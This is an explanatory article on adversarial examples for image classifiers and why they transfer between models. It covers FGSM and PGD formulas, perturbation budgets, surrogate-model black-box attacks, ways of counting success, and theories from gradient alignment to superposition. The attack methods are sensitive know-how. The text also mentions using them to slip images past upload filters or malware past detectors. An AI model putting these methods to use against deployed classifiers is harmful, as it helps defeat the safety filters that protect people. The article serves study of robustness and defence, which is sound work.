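# Why adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers, and how negative-class guidance can strengthen transfer

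## What it means for an adversarial example to transfer

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while a person still sees the original class. In image classification, the alteration is usually a faint pattern of noise over the whole picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known illustration. GoogLeNet correctly classified a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon after a change to each pixel about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

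An adversarial example transfers when it is made on one model and also fools another. This often happens even when the two models have different architectures and were trained on different images. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a classifier, or even send it a test image, may still be able to attack it using a model of their own. Some attack methods try to make transfer more likely by pushing an image towards a wrong class, such as "ship" for a picture of a dog, instead of only away from the correct one. Judging whether this helps requires knowing how a classifier scores an image and how an attacker exploits those scores.

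### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 of them, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The network combines these through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and ends with one raw score for each class. That score is the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

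$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a panda photograph the logits 2 for panda, 1 for gibbon and −1 for bucket. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, here panda.

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly such an output fits the truth. For an image $x$ with true class $y$ it is the negative logarithm of the probability of that class, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) write it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*:

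$$J(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$$

The panda photograph has a loss of 0.35. If the probability of "panda" fell to 5%, the loss would rise to 3.0. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss over a large set of images. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes an image's pixels to raise the loss on that image.

The attacker uses the gradient of the loss to choose which adjustments to make. With respect to each class's logit, the gradient is $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) uses this form. In the example, the values are −0.295 for panda, +0.259 for gibbon and +0.035 for bucket, so the loss rises fastest when the panda logit falls and the gibbon logit rises, while the bucket logit has little effect. Even the simplest attack therefore makes some use of wrong classes, weighting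 each by the probability the model already gives it. Methods that guide the attack with chosen wrong classes change that weighting.

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, works back through the layers to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x J$. This gradient has one number for each of the 150,528 pixel values. The number's sign shows whether increasing or decreasing that pixel value would raise the loss, and its size shows how sharply.

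### One step or many

The attacker must also limit the changes so that the picture still looks like a panda. Most work on transfer sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the maximum change allowed to any pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues kept ε to 16 or less, because at that size people see only slight noise, if any. Papers often write a budget of 16 as 16/255.

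The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the whole budget in one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Every pixel value moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The reasoning behind the formula is linear. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, then moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With an average weight size of 0.01 (an invented figure) and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing each of 150,528 values by 1/255 moves the score by about 5.9, far more than the one-point gap between panda and gibbon above. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less because its effects mostly cancel out.

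A deep network is only roughly linear, so the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide after a large step. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the same procedure as projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t, y))\right)$$

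Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. (The method is called descent even though it raises the loss, because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative.) With a budget of 16, Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps of size 1. Mądry and colleagues started from random points inside the budget instead of the original image. For each of five images, they ran the search from 100,000 such points, and the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to find an example with a much higher loss.

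An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer can adapt either formula by replacing the true class $y$ with the target class $t$ and the plus sign with a minus, so that each step lowers the loss for $t$. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability, which produces mistakes such as classifying a dog as an airplane.

### What the attacker can reach

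An attacker needs the network's weights to compute $\nabla_x J$, and may not have them. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access and runs the formulas on the model under attack. Any setting with less access is usually called "black-box", a term that covers two quite different situations.

In one setting, the attacker can send queries to the model and read the answers. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, classifies this access by how much the model returns: only the label, scores for the few most likely classes, or scores for all classes. The attacker can use the replies to estimate a gradient or search by trial and error, but this can take many queries. One of the survey's comparisons of targeted attacks allowed up to 100,000. A real service may limit the rate of queries, charge for each one or detect the pattern.

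The remaining attacker can neither see the model's weights nor query it. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who wants malware to pass a victim's detection software and cannot test it first. Someone whose image must get past an upload filter on the first attempt would be in a similar position. This is the hardest setting and the one where transfer matters most. An attacker with full access doesn't need transfer, and an attacker who can query the model can use transfer to save some queries, by starting from an example that already fools a similar model. An attacker with neither option depends on transfer almost entirely. Among the attacks they surveyed, Suya and colleagues found only one that succeeded without queries, data or a model of the attacker's own, and it worked by manipulating the frequencies in the image.

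An attacker makes an adversarial example on one model, called the surrogate model, and then tries it on another, called the victim model. Many papers call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class. An attacker can download a published surrogate, train one on their own data, or, if they can query the victim, train one to imitate its outputs. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, notes that an attacker who trains on separate data relies somewhat on luck, and that imitating the victim more closely improves the rate of transfer.

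In published experiments, "no access" to the victim model is often less strict than it sounds. According to Suya and colleagues, in the most studied setting the surrogate was trained on the same data as the victim or on very similar data. Owners of commercial systems seldom reveal their training data, and the attack's success rate can drop considerably without this overlap.

An adversarial example that fools the surrogate may not fool the victim, and a more thorough attack on the surrogate can transfer less well. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used ResNet-50 to make adversarial examples from 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested them on other models. The iterated method took ten steps.

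| Model | Fooled by one-step examples | Fooled by iterated examples |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate itself) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% |

VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like the surrogate, ResNet-50, while ViT is a vision transformer. Iterating the attack slightly more than doubles its success on the surrogate but lowers it on all three victims. The extra steps seem to fit the example to details of ResNet-50 that the other networks lack.

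### Counting successes

One figure in that table looks odd because the one-step examples fool VGG-16 more often than the model they were made on. VGG-16 may be more fragile, but the formula that Wang and colleagues give for the attack success rate also counts every altered image that the victim gets wrong as a success, even if the victim got the original wrong too.

The stricter practice is to count only images that the victim classified correctly before they were altered. An untargeted attack then succeeds if the victim misclassifies the altered image, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim assigns it the target class. The following invented results are for eight adversarial examples made on a surrogate, all with "bus" as the target class.

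| Image | True class | Victim's answer to original | Surrogate's answer to altered image | Victim's answer to altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | bus | dog |
| 2 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 3 | car | truck | bus | truck |
| 4 | ship | ship | bus | bus |
| 5 | horse | horse | bus | deer |
| 6 | bird | bird | bus | bird |
| 7 | frog | cat | bus | bus |
| 8 | deer | deer | bus | horse |

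Images 3 and 7 don't count because the victim misclassified the originals. Of the remaining six, the victim misclassifies the altered versions of 1, 4, 5 and 8, so the untargeted success rate is 4/6, or 67%. It classifies only image 4 as "bus", so the targeted success rate is 1/6, or 17%.

The same results give different rates when they are counted differently. If all eight images are counted, the untargeted rate is 6/8, or 75%. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" that considers only examples that already fooled the surrogate. Among the six valid images, five examples fooled the surrogate and four of those also fooled the victim, so the fooling rate is 80%. Each of these figures is correct, but an 80% in one paper and a 67% in another may describe identical attacks.

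Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, avoided part of the difficulty by choosing 100 images that all five of their models classified correctly. They reported the victim's remaining accuracy, which for one attack was 5% to 39% across pairs of different models, or an untargeted success rate of 61% to 95%. The changes to the images were large, with a root mean square of about 23 on the 255-point pixel scale, which no example within a budget of 16 could reach. Targeted examples made on a single model almost never carried their target class over to another, so even a high untargeted rate is little evidence that an attacker can choose the victim's answer.

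### How researchers found transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that brought adversarial examples in deep networks to wide attention. They had expected the exact noise needed to fool a network to be an accident of its training. To test this, they split 60,000 handwritten-digit images from the standard MNIST collection into two non-overlapping halves. They trained two small networks of different shapes on the first half, and a third network, with the same shape as one of those two, on the second half. Then they made examples that fooled one network every time and tested them on the others.

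With the smallest changes that still fooled the first network, the examples fooled the differently shaped network trained on the same half of the data 26.2% of the time, and the network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same changes by an average of 40%, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise stayed below 3%. The 43% rate is the more convincing evidence of transfer because that network shared no training images with the first. However, these were tiny networks tested on grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, and transfer in the other directions was often weaker.

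In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) carried out the first attack on a remotely hosted deep network whose internals they could not see. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to the online service MetaMind, which trained a classifier on them and returned only labels. Then, acting as the attacker, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the service label them, and trained a surrogate on the labelled images. They shifted each image in the direction that most changed the surrogate's output, had the service label the shifted copies, added them to the training set, and trained again. After six rounds the set held 6,400 images. The surrogate classified only 67% of real test digits correctly, but 78.72% of the fast gradient sign examples made on it fooled MetaMind's classifier. For a surrogate that started from 150 genuine MNIST digits,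 the figure was 84.24%.

The budget for those figures was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly five times 16/255. Digits stay readable at that budget because they are almost pure black and white. The same approach, with simpler surrogates, led classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google to misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of the examples after only 800 label queries, according to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). Papernot and colleagues use "transferability" only for the rate on the victim and "success rate" for the rate on the surrogate, so the "success rate" in their tables does not measure transfer.

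Their attack combines queries with transfer, because they trained the surrogate on the victim model's outputs. It shows that hiding a model's weights protects it poorly, but it does not show what happens when the attacker cannot see any outputs. Liu and colleagues soon studied a case closer to that one, using the commercial service Clarifai.

### Two meanings of "negative"

A negative class is any class other than the image's true class. Each picture in ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of the larger experiments, belongs to one of 1,000 classes, so it has 999 negative classes. The target class of a targeted attack is always one of them. Negative-class guidance means using the scores, labels or images of negative classes to steer how an adversarial example is made. *AIM* (2025), for example, guides a targeted attack with a randomly selected picture of the target class.

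Papers that use a triplet loss can turn the word around. This loss comes from metric learning, which trains models to place similar things close together, and it compares three items, an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ and a negative $n$:

$$L = \max(0,\; D(a, p) - D(a, n) + \gamma)$$

$D$ is a distance and $\gamma$ is a margin. Lowering the loss pulls the anchor towards the positive and pushes it away from the negative, which for an attacker is the true class. Li and colleagues use the logits of the image under attack as the anchor, the target class as the positive and the true class as the negative. They added this term because an example that only moves towards the target class may stay so close to its true class that the victim still classifies it correctly. The definition of a negative class given above therefore covers their "positive", the target class, but not their "negative", the true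 class.

A defender wants the opposite movement, so the two senses of "negative" agree. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the triplet loss to train more resistant models. The anchor is an adversarial image, the positive comes from its true class, and the negative is the nearest image from a different class. Szegedy and colleagues use the word in a third way, calling the adversarial examples themselves "adversarial negatives".

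## Theory of why two models share a weakness

An adversarial example transfers only if the changes that raise the surrogate model's loss also raise the victim model's. Most theories of transfer begin by treating both losses as linear near the original image. Under this approximation, transfer depends on the angle between the gradients of the two losses.

### The straight-line approximation

Let $J_v$ be the victim's loss, and let $g_s$ and $g_v$ be the gradients of the surrogate and the victim at the image $x$. For a small change $\delta$,

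$$J_v(x+\delta) \approx J_v(x) + \delta \cdot g_v$$

The dot product multiplies the change in each pixel value by the victim's slope for that value and adds up the results. The attacker does not know $g_v$ and has to choose $\delta$ using $g_s$. Suppose the budget ε limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squares, or ℓ2 norm) instead of the largest change to any one value. The surrogate's loss then rises most when $\delta$ points straight along $g_s$ and uses the full length, so $\delta = \varepsilon\, g_s / \|g_s\|$. Substituting this gives the rise in the victim's loss:

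$$\Delta J_v \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_v}{\|g_s\|} = \varepsilon\,\|g_v\|\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) derived this result and compared it with a white-box attack, where the angle is zero and the loss rises by $\varepsilon\|g_v\|$, so $\cos\theta$ is the fraction of the white-box increase that the transferred attack achieves. If the budget limits each pixel value separately, the attacker changes every value by $\varepsilon$, which raises the victim's loss where the two gradients have the same sign and lowers it where their signs differ.

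An attack can transfer even when two models agree only slightly, as an invented example shows. The surrogate and the victim are both linear classifiers that take 10,000 inputs and give each a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. The attacker changes every input by 0.01 in the direction that moves the surrogate's score towards the wrong answer. Each change contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the surrogate's score moves by 10. If the victim's weights have the same sign as the surrogate's on 60% of the inputs, 6,000 changes move the victim's score towards the wrong answer and 4,000 move it back. The net movement is 2, which is enough to overturn a margin of 1.5, although the cosine between the two sets of weights is only 0.2. If the signs match only by chance, agreement is about 50% and the changes nearly cancel, so the victim's score typically moves by about 0.1, which is too little to overturn that margin.

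The number of inputs matters as much as the agreement. With 100 inputs and the same weights, 60% agreement would move the victim's score by only 0.02. The example also shows why an attacker should make larger changes than are needed to fool the surrogate. A change of 0.0015 per input is enough to fool a surrogate with a margin of 1.5, but fooling the victim takes 0.0075, five times as much. Szegedy and colleagues similarly found that transfer rose steeply when they enlarged their changes by 40%.

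### Gradient size, alignment and a stable loss

Demontis and colleagues' analysis yields three measurable factors that affect transfer. The size of the victim's gradient limits the damage any attack can do, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The alignment of the two gradients, measured by the cosine, determines how much of that damage a transferred attack achieves. The third factor is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at a given point changes when someone retrains the surrogate on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. Variability doesn't appear in the one-step formula, but it matters because a real attack climbs the surrogate's loss in many steps. An irregular loss has peaks that depend on the particular training sample, so the attack can climb to a peak that the victim's loss doesn't have.

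They tested these ideas on handwritten eights and nines. They trained the victim on 5,900 digits and the surrogate on 5,900 others, and attacked without querying the victim. Victims with stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, had smaller gradients and were harder to fool than less regularised versions of the same algorithm. Strongly regularised surrogates had more stable losses and produced examples that transferred better on average, even when they had only a fifth of the training data. Alignment correlated with the error that a transferred attack caused relative to a white-box attack. Tests on Android malware gave the same main results.

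Gradient size and variability are only comparable between models that use the same learning algorithm. In the digit tests, a lightly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.

The cosine is the same whichever model is the surrogate, but the transfer rate often differs. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made iterated examples from ImageNet photographs with a budget of 15/255. Examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but examples made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. The formula allows for some asymmetry because the victims' gradients and margins differ in size. Noise in the surrogate's gradient may add to this asymmetry. For one image, Wu and colleagues split ResNet-34's gradient into the part that remained after averaging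 over 1,000 noisy copies of the image and the part that averaging removed. A small step along either part fooled ResNet-34, but only a step along the averaged part easily fooled DenseNet-121.

The straight-line approximation is poor at the perturbation budgets most experiments use. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, one-step examples fooled their own surrogate less than half the time. Misalignment can't explain those failures, because the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and itself is exactly 1. In an iterated attack, alignment at the original image may be a poor predictor of alignment at later steps. Even alignment measured during the attack is an imperfect predictor of transfer. In tests on radar signals in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), the attack with the best-aligned gradients did not have the highest transfer rate.

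Alignment does predict some broad patterns. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared where in the input pairs of classifiers were sensitive to adversarial changes. The similarity was close to zero for ordinary pairs and consistently positive for adversarially trained pairs, and plain projected gradient descent attacks transferred better between the latter. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained models also make better surrogates and attributes this to their reliance on more general features.

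### Many shared directions

A gradient gives the best direction for an attack, but other directions may also work. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues estimated how many in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). If an attack needs only a fraction $\rho$ of the rise in loss from a full step along the gradient, any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least $\rho$ will work. For a set of mutually perpendicular directions, the squares of these cosines cannot add up to more than 1, so the set can contain at most $1/\rho^2$ directions. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a set of $\lfloor 1/\rho^2 \rfloor$ such directions exists if there are enough inputs. In the linear example, a full step moves the surrogate's score by 10 and a move of 1.5 is enough, so $\rho$ is 0.15 and there are 44 perpendicular directions.

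Two models are more likely to share vulnerable directions when each has many of them. On MNIST digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled a small fully connected network, and 24.87 of them also fooled a deeper one. Random combinations of the directions they found fooled the first network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89% of the time. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions. An average of 15.18 fooled the first, and only 2.24 of those also fooled the second. The changes had an ℓ2 length of up to 5, or about 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly three times 16/255. A smaller limit on the changes would leave fewer directions.

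Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance to each model's decision boundary, where its answer changes. Along the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the digit, and an ordinary victim's boundary was only 0.32 from the surrogate's. For an adversarially trained victim, the gap was 0.63. A change of length 5 goes well past all of these boundaries.

The data partly explain why the models' boundaries are so similar. Tramèr and colleagues shifted each image of a three or a seven towards the average image of the other digit, without using any model's gradient. They proved that such a shift can fool a classifier if its final weights point roughly along the difference between the class averages in its internal features, and if its earlier layers roughly preserve the direction of the shift. Deep networks need not meet the second condition. The shift cut a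 linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network, which did not meet the second condition, was still 76% accurate.

Kernel method results also suggest that the training data contributes to the shared weakness. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) describes a method that uses the training set and a neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how a very wide network learns, to compute changes that transfer well between models.

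But two models can both be accurate and vulnerable without sharing a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues added two pixels to the centre of each image of a three or a seven. The two pixels had the same sign in sevens and opposite signs in threes. A linear model can't use this pattern because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the two. Without the extra pixels, adversarial examples transferred between the models more than 60% of the time. With them, each model was still easy to fool, but examples made for one didn't fool the other. The pixel pair is an extreme case of a non-robust feature, a pattern that predicts the class but that a small change can destroy.

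### Guarantees for simple classifiers

For linear classifiers, a transferable direction provably exists. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, start from the maximum-margin classifier, the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Its weights can be written as $w^* = \sum_i a_i y_i x_i$, where the $x_i$ are the training images, the labels $y_i$ are +1 or −1, no $a_i$ is negative, and $\sum_i a_i y_i = 0$. Now take any other linear classifier, with weights $w$ and offset $b$, that gets every training image right by a margin of at least $m$. Then

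$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_i a_i y_i (w \cdot x_i + b) \ge m \sum_i a_i > 0$$

We can add the offset freely because the $a_i y_i$ sum to zero. The cosine between $w^*$ and the weights of every such classifier is therefore positive, and a long enough step against $w^*$ will make each of them misclassify an image labelled +1. This guarantee applies to $w^*$, not to the gradient of the attacker's surrogate. Two classifiers can both classify every training image correctly and still have gradients that don't transfer.

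Charles and colleagues extended the result to two linear classifiers trained on separate samples of $n$ images. With probability at least $1 - 4/n^2$, one direction is adversarial for both classifiers on at least this many images from each sample:

$$(1-2q)n - 2BR\sqrt{n} - 4\sqrt{n \ln n}$$

Here $q$ is the share of images that a classifier does not classify correctly with a score of at least 1, $B$ is the largest allowed length of the weights, and $R$ is the largest length of an image. For the linear classifiers in the example above, $B$ is 10, and $R$ is 100 if the inputs run from 0 to 1. With $q$ at 5%, each sample would need about five million images before the formula guaranteed any transfer. Transfer may well happen with far fewer images, but this theorem would not explain it.

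The guarantee for neural networks covers two-layer networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and no negative weights in the output layer. In these networks, the inputs classified as −1 form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. A line drawn from a training image labelled −1 through one labelled +1 leaves the region and never returns. Because the region is convex, moving in the same direction from any other point inside it also eventually leads out. The direction is therefore adversarial for every network of this type that classifies the training images correctly.

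Deep networks mix positive and negative weights and generally have no such convex region. The theorem also sets no limit on the size of the change. A full step along this direction turns the first image into the second, which truly belongs to the other class and so isn't an adversarial example.

Charles and colleagues also trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines on random sets of 10,000 MNIST digits. Adversarial examples made on the networks fooled the linear models much more often than random noise did, while those made on the linear models fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise. This does not necessarily contradict Demontis and colleagues' advice to use simple surrogates. They compared more and less regularised versions of the same algorithm, so a heavily regularised network may be a good surrogate where a linear model is a poor one.

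### Bounds based on similarity and smoothness

*TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) derives bounds that also cover nonlinear models. The bounds use the lowest and highest cosine between the two models' gradients across all inputs and labels, written $S_{min}$ and $S_{max}$. They also require both models to be β-smooth, meaning that moving an input by a distance $d$ changes the gradient by at most $\beta d$. A linear score has a β of zero.

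Their lower bound on the probability of transfer has the form $C - k\sqrt{1 - S_{min}}$. The values of $C$ and $k$ depend on the budget, the models' error rates and smoothness, and how well the attack works on the surrogate. For a targeted attack, the upper bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_s + \xi_v}{\ell_{min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1 + S_{max}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

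where $\xi_s$ and $\xi_v$ are the models' average losses on unaltered images, $\ell_{min}$ is the lowest loss either model gives the target class on any input, and $B$ is now a cap on the length of the gradients.

As an invented example, suppose the two average losses add up to 0.1, with $\ell_{min} = 3$ and $\varepsilon B = 1$. If $\beta\varepsilon^2$ is 0.2, the bound is 12.5% when $S_{max}$ is 1 and falls only to 9% when $S_{max}$ is 0. If $\beta\varepsilon^2$ is 1, the bound for an $S_{max}$ of 0 rises to 34%. Making the gradients perpendicular therefore gives little protection unless the models are also smooth. Yang and colleagues explain why with the example of two jagged boundaries, which can nearly coincide even though their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere.

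Real image classifiers may not satisfy these assumptions. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so there may be no finite β. Because $S_{min}$ is a worst case over all inputs, a single input with opposed gradients can make the lower bound useless. The upper bound applies only while its denominator is positive, and one image that already resembles the target class can make $\ell_{min}$ too small. The theorems give good reason to expect transfer to depend on alignment and smoothness, but we can't use them to predict a success rate for two ImageNet networks.

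More recent bounds have a similar problem, because the attacker cannot measure how the victim differs from the surrogate. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives a bound in which one source of uncertainty shrinks as the attacker uses more surrogates, but that part of the bound describes models drawn from the same distribution as the surrogates, and the victim may not be one of them. The bound in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) combines the flatness of the surrogate's loss with the largest difference between the two models' losses near the example. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) gives a theorem about attacks on models that process both images and text, but it still assumes a smooth victim and a condition linking the gradients of different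 models.

### Why separately trained networks might align

None of these bounds explains why two networks with different random starting weights have similar gradients. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) offers an explanation based on how networks store classes. The last layer of a classifier assigns each class a direction and computes the class's logit from how far the image's internal representation extends along it. ResNet-18 has 512 internal dimensions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Packing more features into a space than it has dimensions is called superposition. With more classes than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so any change that raises one class's logit also affects others.

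Stevinson and colleagues proved that, for a linear network with encoding matrix $W_e$, the most efficient way to raise class $k$ over class $j$ is to change the input in proportion to $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$, where $w_c$ is the direction for class $c$. This change depends only on the angles and lengths of the class directions, so two networks whose class directions differ by a rotation have the same best attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that two networks that compute the same function share every attack on the input, but an attack on one network's internal representation works on the other only if their representations are aligned.

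Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small networks trained on artificial data. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised transfer to 33%, and a correlation pattern linking all the classes in a ring raised it to 98%. When a network had enough dimensions to make all the class directions perpendicular, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Superposition can therefore cause both vulnerability and transfer, though Stevinson and colleagues do not claim it is the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also found evidence of a causal role for superposition in small models and ResNet-18.

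### Which negative class the victim chooses

The straight-line approximation applies to each logit separately. After a change $\delta$, the victim's logit for class $c$ is roughly $z_c(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x z_c(x)$, and the victim predicts the class with the highest logit. Suppose its logits for the panda photograph are again 2, 1 and −1 for panda, gibbon and bucket. An attack that targets "bucket" on the surrogate lowers the victim's panda logit by 0.8, raises gibbon by 0.5 and raises bucket by 1.2. The logits are now 1.2, 1.5 and 0.2, so the victim predicts "gibbon". The bucket logit rose the most, but gibbon started closer to panda. A targeted attack has to raise one class above all the others, which is a much stricter requirement than lowering the true class.

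Most of the theories explain little about the choice of class. Demontis and colleagues analysed problems with two classes, where there is only one possible wrong answer. For targeted attacks, Yang and colleagues bounded the probability that both models output the target class, but did not address what the victim outputs otherwise. Charles and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers with many classes, moving an input far enough along a single direction raises the score of a chosen negative class above that of the true class in every accurate model. However, they noted that a third class may score even higher.

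Tramèr and colleagues shifted images using the difference between class averages, a simple form of negative-class guidance that needs no surrogate model. In a test with all ten digits, they chose a negative class and changed each pixel by 0.3, following the sign of the difference between the average images of the true and negative classes. Accuracy fell to 2% for a linear model and 66% for a convolutional network. They reported only accuracy, so the results do not show how often the models predicted the negative class.

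Superposition gives the most specific prediction, which is that an attack pushing an image from class $s$ towards class $t$ should change the logit of any other class $c$ in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$, where $w$ is a class's direction. If two networks arrange these directions alike, the same unintended classes should rise in both. In a vision transformer trained on small photographs, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised "ship" and lowered "horse", as the class directions predicted. Networks with different random starts arranged their classes similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, and visually similar classes such as cat and dog lay close together.

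The prediction was much weaker in networks with more dimensions for representing the classes. With ten classes in two dimensions, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong regularisation could raise the correlation again, to 0.79, by making the network use fewer dimensions. The transfer rates come from artificial data, so it is still unknown whether class geometry can predict a victim model's wrong label on photographs.

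## Controlled experiments on what makes examples transfer

The theories above attribute transfer to what models have in common, such as their training data, gradients and the way they arrange classes. Researchers have tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time and measuring how often examples still transfer. In the best-known experiment, they trained a classifier on images with the wrong labels.

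### Learning from mislabelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that an attack works by altering patterns that help to identify a class but that people do not notice. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

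$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker makes the most damaging change $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's class, but a faint change to the image can stop it from doing so. A dog's ears are a robust feature because a faint change cannot remove them. A texture slightly more common in photographs of dogs than in other photographs could be a non-robust feature.

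To find out whether attacks really use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a new class for it, either at random or by a fixed rule such as "every dog becomes a frog".
3. They ran a targeted attack on the classifier, changing the dog picture slightly so that the classifier labelled it "frog".
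4. They put the altered picture into the new training set with the label "frog", although a person would still see a dog.
5. After doing this for every training image, they trained a new classifier on the new set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet grouped into a few broad classes. The table gives the new classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test images. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

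| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The visible content of the new training sets does not help a classifier recognise real frogs. With random labels, a picture labelled "frog" is equally likely to show any class. With the fixed rule, it always shows a dog, so a classifier that relied on visible shapes would call real dogs frogs and get almost nothing right. The new classifiers did far better, so the attack must have added something to the dog pictures that real photographs of frogs also contain.

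If these patterns come from the photographs, separately trained models can learn the same ones, and adding them to an image will mislead all of those models. To test whether shared patterns are linked to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. When the same architectures were trained in the ordinary way, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the fixed-rule images. Five architectures is a small sample, though, and they differ in many ways besides the patterns they learn.

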